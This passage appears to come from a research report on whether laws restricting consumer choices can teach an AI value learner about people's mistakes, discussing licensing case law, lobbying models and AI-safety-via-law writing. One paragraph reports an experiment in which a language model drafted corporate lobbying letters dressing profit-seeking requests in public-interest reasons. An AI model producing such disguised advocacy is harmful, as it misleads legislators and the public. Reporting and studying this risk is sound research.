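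Advocates can also answer, for the reasons Olson gave, that consumers will have no voice unless someone is paid to speak for them. On this view, the government support that Ron-El describes helped correct an imbalance. Paying lawyers' fees works similarly, since few people could otherwise afford to sue a carmaker over one car. An advocate who loses a campaign also usually loses far less money than a company that has to redesign its products.

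This is a good defence against the charge of greed, but it does not solve the problem of epistemic capture. Consumer organisations hear mostly from people with complaints, and in the 1970s they encouraged people to complain. Their staff may therefore know a great deal about how a product goes wrong but rather little about how often. Businesses have the opposite problem, because customers who feel cheated may leave without saying why.

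### Lawmakers and voters make mistakes too

Even a legislature that no group had influenced could misjudge which choices are mistakes. Sunstein sees the Cameron Gulbransen Act as an example of the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. As far as the record shows, nobody in Congress compared the likely costs and benefits. The Congressional Budget Office had suggested a cost of about $350 per car, or roughly $6 billion a year. NHTSA later estimated the cost per car at $43 to $45 if the car already had a screen and $132 to $142 if it didn't. When Sunstein asked a senator who was there at the time whether members knew about the cost, the senator "had no idea" what Sunstein was talking about.

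In *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006), the economist Edward Glaeser argued that human error is often a reason to trust government decisions less. A woman who misjudges a loan pays for the mistake herself, so she has a reason to think carefully and learn from it. As Downs pointed out, she has much less reason to take care when she votes on a ballot measure about loans. Businesses also find it cheaper to mislead a few officials than millions of buyers.

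His argument works better for voters and legislators than for agencies. NHTSA ran driving tests, took public comments and revised its estimates, far more than most people do before they buy a car. But in *Behavioral Public Choice* (2015), Kip Viscusi and Ted Gayer argued that agencies also show the biases they cite to justify regulation, and often write the public's misjudgments of risk into policy instead of correcting them. Officials also tend to get more blame for some errors than others. The economist Andrei Shleifer, in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, says that the FDA suffers severe consequences if a few people die from a vaccine but none if thousands catch the disease because it paused the vaccine. An agency in that position may restrict products that most people would be right to choose.

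In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) and later work, Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argued that even unbiased lawmakers would lack the facts they need to correct people's mistakes. Lawmakers would have to know what people really want, how strong each bias is and how much people already compensate for it. Suppose a borrower is always too optimistic about repaying, but she knows this and never borrows more than $400. A law that capped her loans at $200 to correct her optimism would correct for the same bias twice and leave her borrowing less than she should.

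Shared biases can also prevent useful laws. If legislators and voters are as optimistic as borrowers about whether borrowers will repay their loans, they will see little wrong with the loans and may do nothing. A value learner therefore cannot assume that a choice is sound just because no law restricts it.

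## How courts treat laws that look like favours to an industry

American judges have been deciding since the nineteenth century how far to believe a law's stated purpose. When a state bars someone from a trade, that person can sue, and the state usually answers that the law protects the public. Judges have sometimes tested this claim closely and discounted laws because of the politics behind them, and at other times have accepted almost any justification. But judges decide whether a legislature was allowed to pass a law, not whether the law is evidence of a choice mistake.

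### Licensing laws in the state courts, 1885 to 1911

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1868, forbids states from taking away anyone's liberty or property without due process of law, or denying anyone the equal protection of the laws. State judges at the time disapproved of "class legislation", meaning laws that favoured one group without serving the public. They allowed states to license work that required technical knowledge and skill, but had to decide which work qualified.

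Kanazawa (2023) collected 569 state cases about licensing laws for *The Efficiency of Occupational Licensing during the Gilded and Progressive Eras*. He divided 17 occupations into professions (such as medicine, dentistry and law) and other work (such as barbering, plumbing and peddling). He expected licensing to help customers more in the professions, where quality is harder to judge.

Judges struck down laws for professions in 8 percent of constitutional challenges. They struck down 49 laws for other occupations, which Kanazawa reports as 46 percent of challenges, although the 85 cases he lists would make it 58 percent.

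He then allowed for differences between states and periods, the age of the law and the legislature's politics. The estimated chance that a constitutional challenge succeeded was under 3 percent for the professions and 21 percent for other occupations. For technical challenges, such as whether a licence from one county was valid in the next, the estimated chances were 16 percent for the professions and 25 percent for other occupations. The gap was much wider in constitutional cases, where judges had to consider whether the law served the public, so they were not simply siding with the state whenever it regulated a profession.

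*The efficiency of occupational licensing during the Gilded and Progressive eras* (Kanazawa, 2022), an earlier version of the study, quotes some of the judges. In 1901 the Illinois supreme court could not see how the public would gain from making horseshoers practise for four years, pass an exam and pay a fee. In 1906 Washington's supreme court accepted that it could not inquire into legislators' motives for licensing plumbers, but asked "why should a court blindly declare that the public health is involved" when everyone knew that the licensees wanted to control the trade.

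These judges were mostly more sceptical of a law when its benefit was less plausible. Doctors and dentists also organised to obtain licensing, but their laws survived because judges could see what patients might gain. This method is sensible if the judge knows the trade. But judges disagreed about whether licensing plumbers protected public health, and a judge who wrongly thought it didn't could have struck down a useful law.

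The study does not show that the judges were right, because Kanazawa inferred each law's likely benefit from the occupation it covered and did not measure what the law did for customers. Judges belonged to a learned profession themselves and may have trusted similar professions too readily. People chose which laws to challenge, so the laws in these cases may not be typical.

### Why courts stopped asking about motives

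The US Supreme Court used a similar approach in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), when it struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. The majority suspected that legislators had motives other than protecting the bakers' health. By the late 1930s the Court had stopped reviewing business regulation so closely.

In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court upheld the dairy industry's filled-milk ban. It held that judges must uphold a law whose merits are debatable if "any state of facts either known or which could reasonably be assumed" supports it. Chief Judge Deanell Tacha of a federal appeals court quotes this test in *Powers v. Harris* (Tacha 2004) and explains how it works today.

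Courts judge laws that look like favours to an industry under a test called rational-basis review. The law must be rationally related to a legitimate government purpose, and the challenger must rule out every conceivable purpose of that kind. Judges may supply a purpose that the state never mentioned, even if no legislator had it in mind. The state does not need evidence, and the law does not have to work well.

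*Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) shows how little a state has to do to defend such a law. Oklahoma forbade opticians to fit or replace lenses without a prescription from an optometrist or an ophthalmologist, even when the optician could easily copy the old lens. The law sent business to both professions. The Supreme Court admitted that it might be "needless" and "wasteful" in many cases, but upheld it because legislators might have thought that some people would benefit from an eye examination. The Court did not ask how many people would benefit, or whether they would have had an examination anyway.

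Tacha defends this deference by arguing that courts would paralyse state governments if they closely reviewed every state law. Tacha also argues that judges have no fixed standard of the public good for correcting elected legislators, and that federal judges in particular owe respect to the states.

These reasons for letting legislatures decide would apply even if judges knew that a law was a favour to an industry. A ruling that upholds a law under this test is therefore almost no evidence that buyers were making a mistake, and a value learner should not give a law more weight because it survived a court challenge.

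### Three laws about who may sell a coffin

American funeral homes used to sell funerals as a bundle, without separate prices. In the 1980s the Federal Trade Commission made them list prices item by item and let customers buy only what they wanted. Customers could see how much funeral homes marked up caskets, and independent sellers began to undercut them. But in several states, only licensed funeral directors could sell caskets.

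Nathaniel Craigmiles, an ordained minister in Tennessee, opened a casket shop with a partner in March 1999. It was open for about four months and sold steel caskets for $495 to $985, according to the federal trial court's opinion, *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2000). The judge found that funeral directors usually marked caskets up by 250 to 400 percent, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Casket Salesmen Required to Have Embalming Expertise* (2007).

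In 2002, an appeals court struck down a Tennessee rule that required casket sellers to have a funeral director's licence. Judge Boggs wrote for the court that the licence took two years of education and training. *Sixth Circuit Decision Puts Another Nail in Coffin Of State-Imposed Casket Monopolies*, by the Institute for Justice, reports that applicants also had to embalm 25 bodies and that six of the seven members of the licensing board were funeral directors. The Institute is a law firm that campaigns against such rules and represented Craigmiles, who challenged this one. The court thought the law's history contradicted the claim that the rule protected consumers, and it held that protecting a group from competition is not a legitimate purpose.

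Two years later, Tacha's court upheld a nearly identical law in Oklahoma. Kim Powers and Dennis Bridges wanted to sell caskets online, but to get a licence they would have needed 60 hours of college credit and a year's apprenticeship. The trial court found that less than 5 percent of the required training related to selling caskets. Oklahoma did not require a licence to sell urns, gravestones or funeral flowers.

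Tacha held that a state may favour one of its industries over another for its own sake, as long as it breaks no other federal rule. She called such favours the "favored pastime of state and local governments". She cited a Supreme Court ruling that let Iowa tax slot machines at 20 percent on riverboats and 36 percent at racetracks, partly to help the riverboats. If favouring an industry were illegitimate, she argued, courts would have to question every subsidy meant to attract jobs.

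Judge Timothy Tymkovich agreed that the law should stand, but he did not accept that protecting an industry was reason enough to uphold it. The licensing board had used the law against funeral directors who abused customers, so it did protect buyers a little. The scheme also existed before independent and online sellers began to compete, so legislators could not have passed it only to keep them out.

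The second point is good evidence about why the law passed, but not about why it lasted, because a law that began as an honest attempt to protect buyers can survive because it protects sellers. Tymkovich himself thought the limits on casket sales had outlived any usefulness and now seemed to harm consumers. Legislators introduced a bill to relax the law three times between 1999 and 2003, but it never got out of committee.

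In the third case, 38 Benedictine monks in Louisiana began selling wooden caskets after Hurricane Katrina destroyed the timber they had sold for income. They charged $1,500 and $2,000, much less than funeral homes did. The state's funeral board, eight of whose nine members had to come from the funeral industry, ordered them to stop.

In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille*, Higginbotham (2013) wrote the appeals court's opinion striking down the rule. He accepted that judges may suggest a purpose for a rule after it is made, but not that they may invent facts to support it. He therefore compared the board's claims with what the trial had shown.

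| How the board said the rule helped | What the court found |
|---|---|
| Buyers get expert advice | The required training covered neither caskets nor how to counsel the grieving. Every customer already paid a funeral director a fee of $3,000 to $4,000 that included advice on caskets. |
| Buyers avoid dishonest sellers | The FTC had found no evidence that independent sellers were doing consumers significant harm. The state's general law against unfair trading already covered all sellers. |
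| The public is safer | Louisiana required no casket for burial and set no standards for making one. People could build their own or buy from an unlicensed seller in another state. |

Most of this evidence is about what the rule did for buyers. It is easier to collect long afterwards because it does not depend on finding out who lobbied for the rule.

The exemption for sellers in other states may have an innocent explanation, though it looks especially damaging because, if buying from an unlicensed seller were a mistake, it would be one wherever the seller lived. The US Constitution limits how far a state can interfere with trade between states, and Tacha noted that Oklahoma's board enforced its law so as to avoid a conflict with that limit. The exemption may therefore reflect what the state had the power to do as well as what legislators cared about. The constitutional limit does not explain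 Louisiana's lack of any standards for caskets.

The casket laws could be a pretext even though casket buyers did make mistakes. Every witness who addressed the point at the Oklahoma trial agreed that people buying a casket just after a death may be especially vulnerable to pressure. But according to Higginbotham, the funeral homes were the sellers who had been a problem for consumers, and the law gave the funeral homes a monopoly. A value learner could reasonably conclude that grieving people often overpay, but not that they were wrong to buy from the monks.

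Higginbotham accepted some laws with selfish motives behind them. His court had recently upheld a Houston permit scheme that put small taxi companies at a disadvantage because, even if the city partly wanted to protect larger companies, it also had a legitimate interest in full-service taxis. He read the Supreme Court's rulings on favoured industries the same way. New Orleans, for example, could ban most food carts from its French Quarter but exempt long-established ones, because it wanted to preserve the area's character and attract tourists.

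The Supreme Court declined to review the Louisiana ruling, as the Institute for Justice's *Victory Is Now Final For Louisiana Monks* (2013) reports. Each federal appeals court sets precedents only for its own region, so the courts still disagree about whether protecting an industry is reason enough for a law.

Oklahoma's rule has been challenged again. In May 2025 Governor Kevin Stitt vetoed a bill that would have renewed the state's Funeral Board and kept the rule, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), but the rule remained in force. Candice Mentink and Todd Collard, who sell specialty caskets in the town of Calvin, sued in 2026. Hoberock (2026) reported in *Oklahoma couple challenges casket law after state hands them $4,000 fine* that a county judge refused on 30 July to dismiss their case, which lets it proceed but does not decide it. Institute for Justice lawyers say the couple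 are relying on Oklahoma's constitution, so they do not need to overturn Tacha's reading of the federal one.

### Boards run by competitors

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court considered who makes the decisions on a licensing board. Six of the North Carolina board's eight members were practising dentists. When beauticians and others began to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board. Few of them mentioned harm to customers, and most objected mainly to the low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, although the state's dentistry law did not mention whitening.

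Competitors who agree to drive out cheaper rivals normally break antitrust law. State governments are exempt, and the board argued that it was part of the state. The Court ruled that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is exempt only when the state actively supervises its decisions.

The FTC did not have to prove that the dentists acted in bad faith. The Court recognised that professionals can mix ethical standards with self-interest without noticing it. Its rule therefore depends on facts outsiders can check, namely who sits on the board and whether anyone independent reviews its actions. A value learner could use the same facts to give a board's decision less weight.

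The ruling covers only what boards do on their own authority. A legislature can still pass a law that protects dentists or funeral directors without breaking antitrust law. In the casket cases, the boards that enforced the restriction said it was in the statute.

### Two ways to read a statute that may be a bargain

Courts seldom strike laws down, but they constantly have to interpret them. In the 1980s the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Jonathan Macey proposed different ways for judges to take interest groups into account when interpreting laws. *The Politics of Unregulation* (Kahn 1990) describes both proposals and criticises them, along with others like them.

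Easterbrook treated many statutes as bargains. A group won certain terms from the legislature, and its opponents may have stopped it from winning more. A judge who extends the law to cases it does not mention gives the group something it failed to get. On this view, judges should read such laws narrowly and not extend them beyond their text.

Macey wanted judges to enforce the public-spirited purpose that a law's sponsors declared, even if the sponsors privately wanted something else. Groups declare such purposes to win votes, as supporters of the 2005 bankruptcy law did. Enforcing the declared purpose would not weaken a law that really serves the public, but it would give an interest group less of what it lobbied for, making it less worthwhile to disguise a favour as consumer protection.

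Louisiana's casket law shows how the reasoning under the two rules can differ. The law defined funeral directing as "the operation of a funeral home", including any service connected with buying or selling caskets. The monks sold caskets but ran no funeral home, and Higginbotham doubted that this definition covered them. Under Easterbrook's rule, that doubt is enough to let the monks sell. Under Macey's, the judge asks whether covering independent sellers would protect buyers. On the FTC's evidence it would not, so the monks could sell under this rule too.

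But if the FTC had found that independent sellers routinely frightened widows into buying the most expensive model, the choice of rule would matter. The sellers would still need no licence under Easterbrook's rule, because the legislature had not clearly included them. Macey's rule would give the judge good reason to read the definition broadly and require them to get a licence.

Oklahoma's law was clearer, since it defined a funeral director as anyone who sells funeral merchandise to the public. Under Easterbrook's rule, a court would apply that definition to Powers as written. Macey's rule would give a judge a reason to look for an exception, but he also wanted judges to keep to traditional methods of interpretation, which leave little room for one when the words are plain.

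Someone using laws as evidence would, under Easterbrook's rule, avoid generalising from a law to choices it does not mention. They would not treat a ban on unlicensed casket sales as evidence about unlicensed gravestone sales. Under Macey's rule, they would check each provision against the law's declared purpose, for example by considering the labelling rules in the 1886 margarine law separately from the tax.

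### Whether "captured" just means "bad"

In 1991 the legal scholar Einer Elhauge objected that nobody can call an interest group's influence excessive without first deciding how much influence it should have had. The number of people on each side does not settle this, because a funeral director who could lose a livelihood arguably deserves more of a hearing than a customer who could save a few hundred dollars once in a lifetime. The critic must therefore have a view on what the legislature should have done. Calling the law captured then adds little to calling it bad, and a judge who strikes it down is overruling elected legislators because of a difference of opinion.

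Kahn similarly complained that economists who write on regulation had never adequately defined the public interest and seemed to equate it with efficiency, taking the existing distribution of income for granted. Voters may reasonably want a law that makes the economy slightly less efficient but moves money to people who need it more.

He also thought that these writers worried too much about the laws that interest groups obtain and too little about the ones they block. If courts make it harder to pass or enforce laws, they help any industry that wants to avoid regulation. Simpson, a lawyer for Craigmiles, argues instead that favours to special interests flourish because courts refuse to police legislatures. Both effects are possible, and which is larger depends on whether a state has more bad laws or lacks more good ones.

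Elhauge added that interest groups can influence courts too. They can choose which cases to bring, pay for better lawyers and keep suing until they find a sympathetic judge. An organisation that opposes such licensing on principle helped bring the casket cases, and a minister and a monastery made unusually appealing plaintiffs.

Judges can answer much of Elhauge's objection by testing a law against the purpose its defenders claim for it. Louisiana's board said that its rule protected buyers. Higginbotham had to decide only whether the rule did anything for buyers, without weighing their interests against those of funeral directors. Two judges with opposite views on regulation could look at the training, the fees and the FTC's findings and agree that it did not. Kahn warned that even the most self-serving law usually has some public purpose as a fig leaf, but a court can still test the purpose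 the sponsors chose.

This reply does not work when a law's defenders openly give a second reason. The preamble to the EU's ban on meat names mentions farmers' difficulties as well as clear information for shoppers. A judge who found that the ban did nothing for shoppers would still have to decide whether helping farmers was reason enough. Tacha and Higginbotham disagreed about whether helping funeral directors was reason enough, and no evidence about buyers could have settled that disagreement. A value learner can still recognise that a reason is unrelated to buyers' mistakes without deciding whether it is legitimate.

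## What a law shows about a mistake once lobbying is allowed for

A judge who suspects that funeral directors obtained a law for their own benefit must still uphold it or strike it down, but a value learner can count it as weak evidence. The learner can treat a law that restricts a choice as a label marking that choice as a mistake, then discount the label, or give it less weight, because the law may have passed for other reasons. How large the discount should be depends on how lobbying changes which laws pass.

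### Law as a record of values

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) made an early and detailed case for teaching AI systems human values from law. Nobody can write down in advance what an AI system should do in every situation. Legislators and people who sign contracts have the same problem, and lawyers have spent centuries working out ways to handle it. Nay thought that contracts and standards, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty, could teach a system to serve one person well, and that statutes and regulations could teach it what everyone else would object to.

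He compared law with the other sources researchers had suggested: opinion surveys, people who label situations as ethical or unethical, and the beliefs of AI developers. Unlike these sources, legislatures have an authoritative way to combine the views of millions of people who disagree, and they revise their laws as opinion changes. Polls cover only mainstream issues, and the answers depend on the wording, whereas a legislator who misjudges the public may lose an election.

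Nay conceded that law is "partly a reflection of historically contingent political power" but argued that it is still the most legitimate source available if "properly parsed". He accepted that special interests influence legislation, but called legislation "largely reflective of citizen beliefs". He left the question of how to weight different laws to future research.

A legitimate law can still be poor evidence of buyers' mistakes. An elected legislature passed Oklahoma's casket rule and a federal court upheld it, but an observer can learn very little from it about people who buy caskets. Citizens' beliefs also differ from buyers' own values. A loan cap may perfectly reflect what voters think of two-week loans, even if most of them have never taken one. Nay mainly wanted public law to stop AI systems from harming third parties and to help people coordinate, so a value learner that uses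 a law to find buyers' mistakes relies on it for more than he did.

Laws should, in theory, carry information. Dharmapala and McAdams (2003), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law*, applied an eighteenth-century result about voting to legislatures. If each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. For example, if each of 101 legislators has a 55 percent chance of judging correctly whether smoking in public places harms bystanders, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. A citizen who knows as much as any single legislator can therefore learn from a smoking ban.

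The result depends on the legislators making up their minds separately. If all 101 rely on one trade association's briefing, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the majority will be right only 55 percent of the time. Dharmapala and McAdams considered how lobbying affects their argument.

### Whether a powerful minority can game the law

Johnston (2023), in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, trusted legislation more than Nay did. Because people often behave inconsistently and irrationally, he wanted AI systems to "do as we say, not as we do", where "say" means "legislate". He argued that democratic law reflects shared values and that a minority, "however powerful, cannot game laws to achieve selfish ends". Yet he listed corruption and "susceptibility to gaming" among the fair criticisms of legal systems. His argument makes more sense as a description of how democracies ought to make law,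 through rational negotiation and with the agreement of a large majority of those affected.

It is wrong as a description of real laws. Dairy farmers won a tax on margarine that honest sellers had to pay. Lenders won a bankruptcy law that made filing more expensive even for people who were not abusing the system. Professional associations often won licensing laws within five years of forming, and those laws exempted existing practitioners.

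The evidence better supports the weaker claim that minorities rarely get everything they want and usually need a reason that outsiders can accept. The card companies campaigned for about eight years and got a weaker means test than they had asked for. Small-loan lenders believed that they could not pass their bill without a charity's approval. But this does little to help a value learner, because a group that needs a respectable reason will supply one, so self-interested laws come with consumer protection arguments.

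AI has made such arguments easy to produce. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, gave an OpenAI language model summaries of bills in Congress and companies' descriptions of their business. The model's answers on whether a bill was relevant to a company were correct in 75 percent of 485 cases, only slightly better than the 71 percent it would have scored by always answering no. Nay also had the model write letters to the bills' sponsors. Its first letter for a drug company supported a bill to let Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, negotiate drug prices, and its only request was for extra incentives for drug companies to take part.

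Nay then told the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits but to give broader reasons for them. The new letter asked the negotiators to take account of the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing, so that prices would be "fair and reasonable". Today's models are far more capable. Nay worried that AI lobbying would corrupt law as a source of information about human values, although human lobbying had already done this to many of the laws in question. He also pointed out that cheaper lobbying could help non-profit groups and individual citizens. That would let some people lobby who, in Olson's theory, never organise.

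### Obeying a law without believing it

More recent work is mostly about whether AI systems should obey the law and how they should interpret it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field. It treats compliance with the law as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical behaviour, necessary but not sufficient, because the law leaves out much of what people care about. It leaves open what a system should do about laws that reflect inequalities of power, such as a tax law that harms most people but that nobody has challenged. A system that chose which laws to obey could weaken the principle that the law applies equally to everyone.

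A value learner can avoid this danger by giving laws less weight as evidence of people's mistakes while still obeying them. An AI shopping assistant in Oklahoma could refuse to order a casket from an unlicensed local seller because the law forbids the sale, without concluding that the customer was wrong to want it. An assistant that took Oklahoma's law as proof of a mistake would steer customers away from cheaper caskets even in states with no such rule.

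*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI models to judges. Both extend patterns from past cases to new ones, and both need a way to choose when several extensions fit. Caputo draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wanted judges to choose by general moral principles, and on Cass Sunstein's work on reasoning by analogy. He asks whose values should guide the choice and leaves open whether the law's answers are the best ones. These ways of reasoning are more useful for applying a rule than for finding out whether it was a favour to an interest group. An AI model could extend the casket rule to gravestones by a flawless analogy and still be wrong about whether either rule protects buyers.

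Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers build AI agents to obey the law, and argued that the political process is meant to make law reflect a broad consensus. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this claim "only partially true", because laws lag behind social change and can embody the biases of dominant groups, as O'Keefe's group acknowledged. Hernandez Delgado adds that to follow the spirit of a law, a system must already understand its moral and social purpose, and so needs some of the knowledge of values that the law was supposed to provide. Discounting a law for lobbying raises a similar difficulty, since nobody can judge how much of the law is a favour to an interest group without some independent idea of what helps people.

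*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and denies that modern societies have one set of moral and civic values for the law to record. It argues that appeals to common values hide deep inequalities, and that law in a capitalist society continues to give some players a permanent advantage. If that is right, correcting for lobbying will not recover "the people's values" from their statutes. But a choice mistake is judged by the borrower's own values, so a value learner can look for mistakes without assuming that everyone else shares those values.

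### How lobbying lowers the bar for a law

A rough formula for the discount follows from the politician in the model used by Carollo and colleagues, who weighs contributions against general welfare. Let B be the net gain of organised groups from a law, which is what its supporters gain minus what its organised opponents lose. Let W be the law's effect on general welfare and ψ the weight that the politician puts on it. Passing a law also has a fixed cost, κ. In the full model this is the cost of setting up a regulatory programme, and licence fees must cover it, but Carollo and colleagues say that the same logic applies to legislators' time and political capital. If κ is treated simply as a hurdle, a law passes when

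B + ψW > κ

and therefore when

W > (κ − B) / ψ

When a law passes, an observer who knows B, ψ and κ learns only that W is above this threshold. Each extra unit of lobbying for the law lowers the threshold by 1/ψ. Once B is larger than κ, the threshold is negative and some harmful laws pass.

B includes gains in principle as well as in profit. *Expressive law and social norms* (Nadler, 2024) contrasts the usual picture of lawmaking, in which groups fight over money and power, with one in which they fight over what is good or right. In the formula, a temperance campaigner who would give $1,000 to see bars shut on Sundays lowers the threshold as much as a bootlegger who would give $1,000 for the same law.

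To illustrate the size of the effect with a hypothetical example, suppose W follows a bell curve across the bills a legislature considers, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that half the bills would help people and half would harm them. Let ψ be 1 and κ be 0.5. The average W of bills above a threshold t is φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t)), where φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t and 1 − Φ(t) is the share of bills above t. At a threshold of 0.5, the average is 0.352 / 0.309, or 1.14.

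| Lobbying | Threshold for W | Bills that pass | Average W of passed laws | Passed laws that do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (B = 0) | 0.5 | 31% | 1.14 | none |
| Strong support (B = 1.5) | −1 | 84% | 0.29 | 41% |
| Opposition (B = −1) | 1.5 | 7% | 1.94 | none |

With strong support from a lobby, about two in five of the laws that pass do harm. Their average effect is still slightly above zero because the worst bills fail even with that support, so a value learner should discount such a law heavily but not ignore it. A law that passes over opposition deserves more weight than one that nobody lobbied about. However, B is the net figure for all organised groups. Carmakers fought the lemon laws, but car dealers wanted them, so the threshold for those laws may have been much lower than the carmakers' opposition suggests.

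The discount also depends on ψ. If ψ is 50, near the bottom of the range that Goldberg and Maggi estimated for American trade policy, the average W of passed laws is 0.80 without lobbying and 0.79 with strong lobbying support, so a value learner could ignore lobbying. If ψ is 0.25, a bill with strong lobbying support passes almost regardless of its merits, and the average W of such laws falls to about zero.

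These figures assume that legislators know W. If their information instead accounts for only half of the variation in W, and they allow for their own uncertainty, the average effect of a passed law falls from 1.14 to 0.92 without lobbying and from 0.29 to 0.11 with strong support. The fall is proportionally larger for the lobbied law, which had little evidence behind it to begin with.

### When lobbying is itself a clue

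The example also assumes that B and W are independent, meaning that the strength of the lobbying is unrelated to a bill's merits. The licensing evidence suggests that they are related. In the model used by Carollo and colleagues, both an association's members and society do better when customers value the required training. This fits the finding that states license riskier work more often and earlier.

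The members are also part of the public, so their gain counts towards W. Both effects make B and W rise together.

However, states were more likely to regulate an occupation when immigration brought more competitors into it, even if the newcomers did not make the service more dangerous. The arrival of Italian barbers, for example, did not make haircuts less safe. When incumbents gain mainly by excluding rivals, everyone else's losses may grow with those gains.

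Suppose that bills with a B of 1.5 have an average W of 0.5 before the legislature votes, because groups mostly lobby for rules that customers value. The laws that pass then have an average W of 0.64, and 26 percent of them do harm. If lobbying is equally strong but the average before the vote is −0.5, because groups mostly lobby to keep rivals out, the laws that pass have an average W of 0.01, and 55 percent of them do harm.

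A value learner should ask how a group would gain from a law, as well as how much. For example, an association's support for a training requirement is a better sign that the law addresses a real mistake if the association's own members would have to do the training.

### What the absence of a law shows

A value learner will also encounter choices that no law restricts, and may too readily treat them as sound. If a legislature considered a bill and rejected it, applying the formula in reverse shows that W was below the threshold.

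In the example, bills that fail without any lobbying have an average W of −0.51. Bills that fail despite strong support average −1.53, and none of them would have helped, so the failure of a well-supported bill is better evidence of its merits than its success would have been. Bills that fail against organised opposition average only −0.14, and 46 percent of them would have done good, so their failure is almost no evidence of their merits.

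In 2005, House leaders blocked amendments to the bankruptcy bill on disclosure and fees. Lenders had good reason to oppose these rules, so their absence from the law is poor evidence that borrowers understood their credit cards.

Cases where a bill fails despite one-sided lobbying for it are harder to find, because a bill with a strong lobby behind it often has a lobby against it. In March 2026, the EU left "burger" off its list of protected meat names. Farmers had lobbied to protect the word, but consumer groups, environmentalists and German food retailers had lobbied against protecting it, so the net pressure for protection may have been close to zero or even negative. If only farmers had lobbied, the decision would be good evidence that protecting the word would do harm.

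Fixed costs matter as well, since a trade may be too small to pay for a licensing board. If κ in the example is 2 and nobody lobbies, the average W of the bills that fail is −0.06, close to the average for all bills. The calculation does not apply to the many choices that are unrestricted because nobody proposed a restriction, since the legislature never judged what a restriction would do.

### A law can help people who made no mistake

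Even a value learner that knew W exactly could not tell from it whether anyone had made a choice mistake. In the model used by Carollo and colleagues, customers never make one. They know what a worker's training is worth to them and spend accordingly, yet licensing can still make society better off by raising the average quality of the work. A beneficial licensing law would therefore be no evidence of mistakes in that model.

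A law against fraud can help even careful buyers. Suppose a shopper values butter at 30 cents a pound and margarine at 10 cents, and knows that half of the tubs sold as butter contain margarine. A pound from one of these tubs is worth 20 cents to her on average, so she is right not to pay 25 cents, which is what honest butter costs to make. If a law stops the fraud, she can buy real butter for 25 cents and gain 5 cents a pound. A shopper who had trusted the seller and paid 25 cents for margarine would have made a choice mistake, and she would benefit from the law too. The benefit alone therefore does not show how many shoppers were fooled.

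Laws can also help people coordinate. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, McAdams argues that law can change behaviour in this way, and by signalling information, without threatening punishment. A rule about which side of the road to drive on helps everyone, including drivers who were already guessing as well as anyone could. Other laws protect third parties, such as a child behind a reversing car.

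Extending the earlier example, suppose a value learner starts with a 50% probability that most people who take a certain kind of loan are making a mistake. Bills to restrict the loan have an average W of 0.5 if most borrowers are making a mistake and −0.5 if not. The standard deviation is 1 in both cases, and ψ and κ are as before.

| Circumstances in which the bill passes | Chance of passing if borrowers are mostly mistaken | Chance of passing if they are not | Chance that they are mistaken, given that it passed |
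|---|---|---|---|
| No lobbying | 50% | 16% | 76% |
| Strong support (B = 1.5) | 93% | 69% | 57% |
| Opposition (B = −1) | 16% | 2% | 87% |
| No lobbying, but the law also protects third parties | 84% | 50% | 63% |

The last column comes from comparing the two chances of passing. With strong support, the bill would probably pass whether or not borrowers were mistaken, so its passage raises the value learner's probability that they were mistaken only from 50 to 57 percent.

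In the last row, protecting third parties adds 1 to W whether or not borrowers are mistaken. This gives legislators another reason to pass the bill, so it weakens the law as evidence of a mistake, just as lobbying does. A value learner should therefore give less weight to a law passed for reasons unrelated to the buyer's own interests, even if those reasons are admirable. This applies to the rear-view camera rule, although carmakers' opposition makes that rule stronger evidence.

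The best evidence that consumers were making a mistake would be a law that did little good unless they were, and that no organised group stood to gain from. The ban on fees in the Uniform Small Loan Law, which the lenders had not wanted, comes fairly close. Borrowers who misjudged the total fees had much more to gain from the ban than those who added them up correctly, since a lender could charge the second group the same total as interest, at least up to the legal limit.

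## How a value learner could estimate the discount, and where that fails

The right discount for a law depends on how hard groups lobbied for it and how much legislators cared about everyone else. A value learner would have to estimate both, because neither appears in the statute. Researchers have already tried most of the tools it would need, though for other purposes. Journalists have traced bills to the groups that wrote them, statisticians have measured how accurate observers are without knowing the right answers, and economists have measured what some laws did for consumers. Nobody appears to have combined these tools to estimate how far to trust laws as labels, so any method would be untested.

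### Clues in the law and its history

Five features of a law hint at whether it passed because buyers were making a mistake:

- Who lobbied for it. States often regulated a profession within five years of the founding of its state association.
- Who is exempt. Oklahoma required a licence to sell caskets but not to sell urns or gravestones.
- Whether incumbents are grandfathered. Most licensing statutes excuse existing practitioners from at least some of what they demand of newcomers.
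- Whether legislators passed over a milder remedy. In 1902 Congress taxed yellow margarine heavily when it could have required makers to press the product's name into every block.
- Whether the rule fits the alleged mistake. The small loan law's ban on fees fits well, because lenders used fees to hide what a loan cost.

Judges use some of the same clues when they test a law for pretext. Each clue can mislead. For example, legislators may grandfather a 60-year-old plumber out of fairness, or because a useful law would not pass otherwise.

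Finding out who wanted a law is often hard. Reporters at USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity spent two years trying. The two newspapers used a computer program to compare nearly a million bills with known model bills, which interest groups and others draft for legislators to introduce. They found at least 10,000 bills from an eight-year period that legislators had copied almost entirely from these models, and more than 2,100 of them became law. More than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry.

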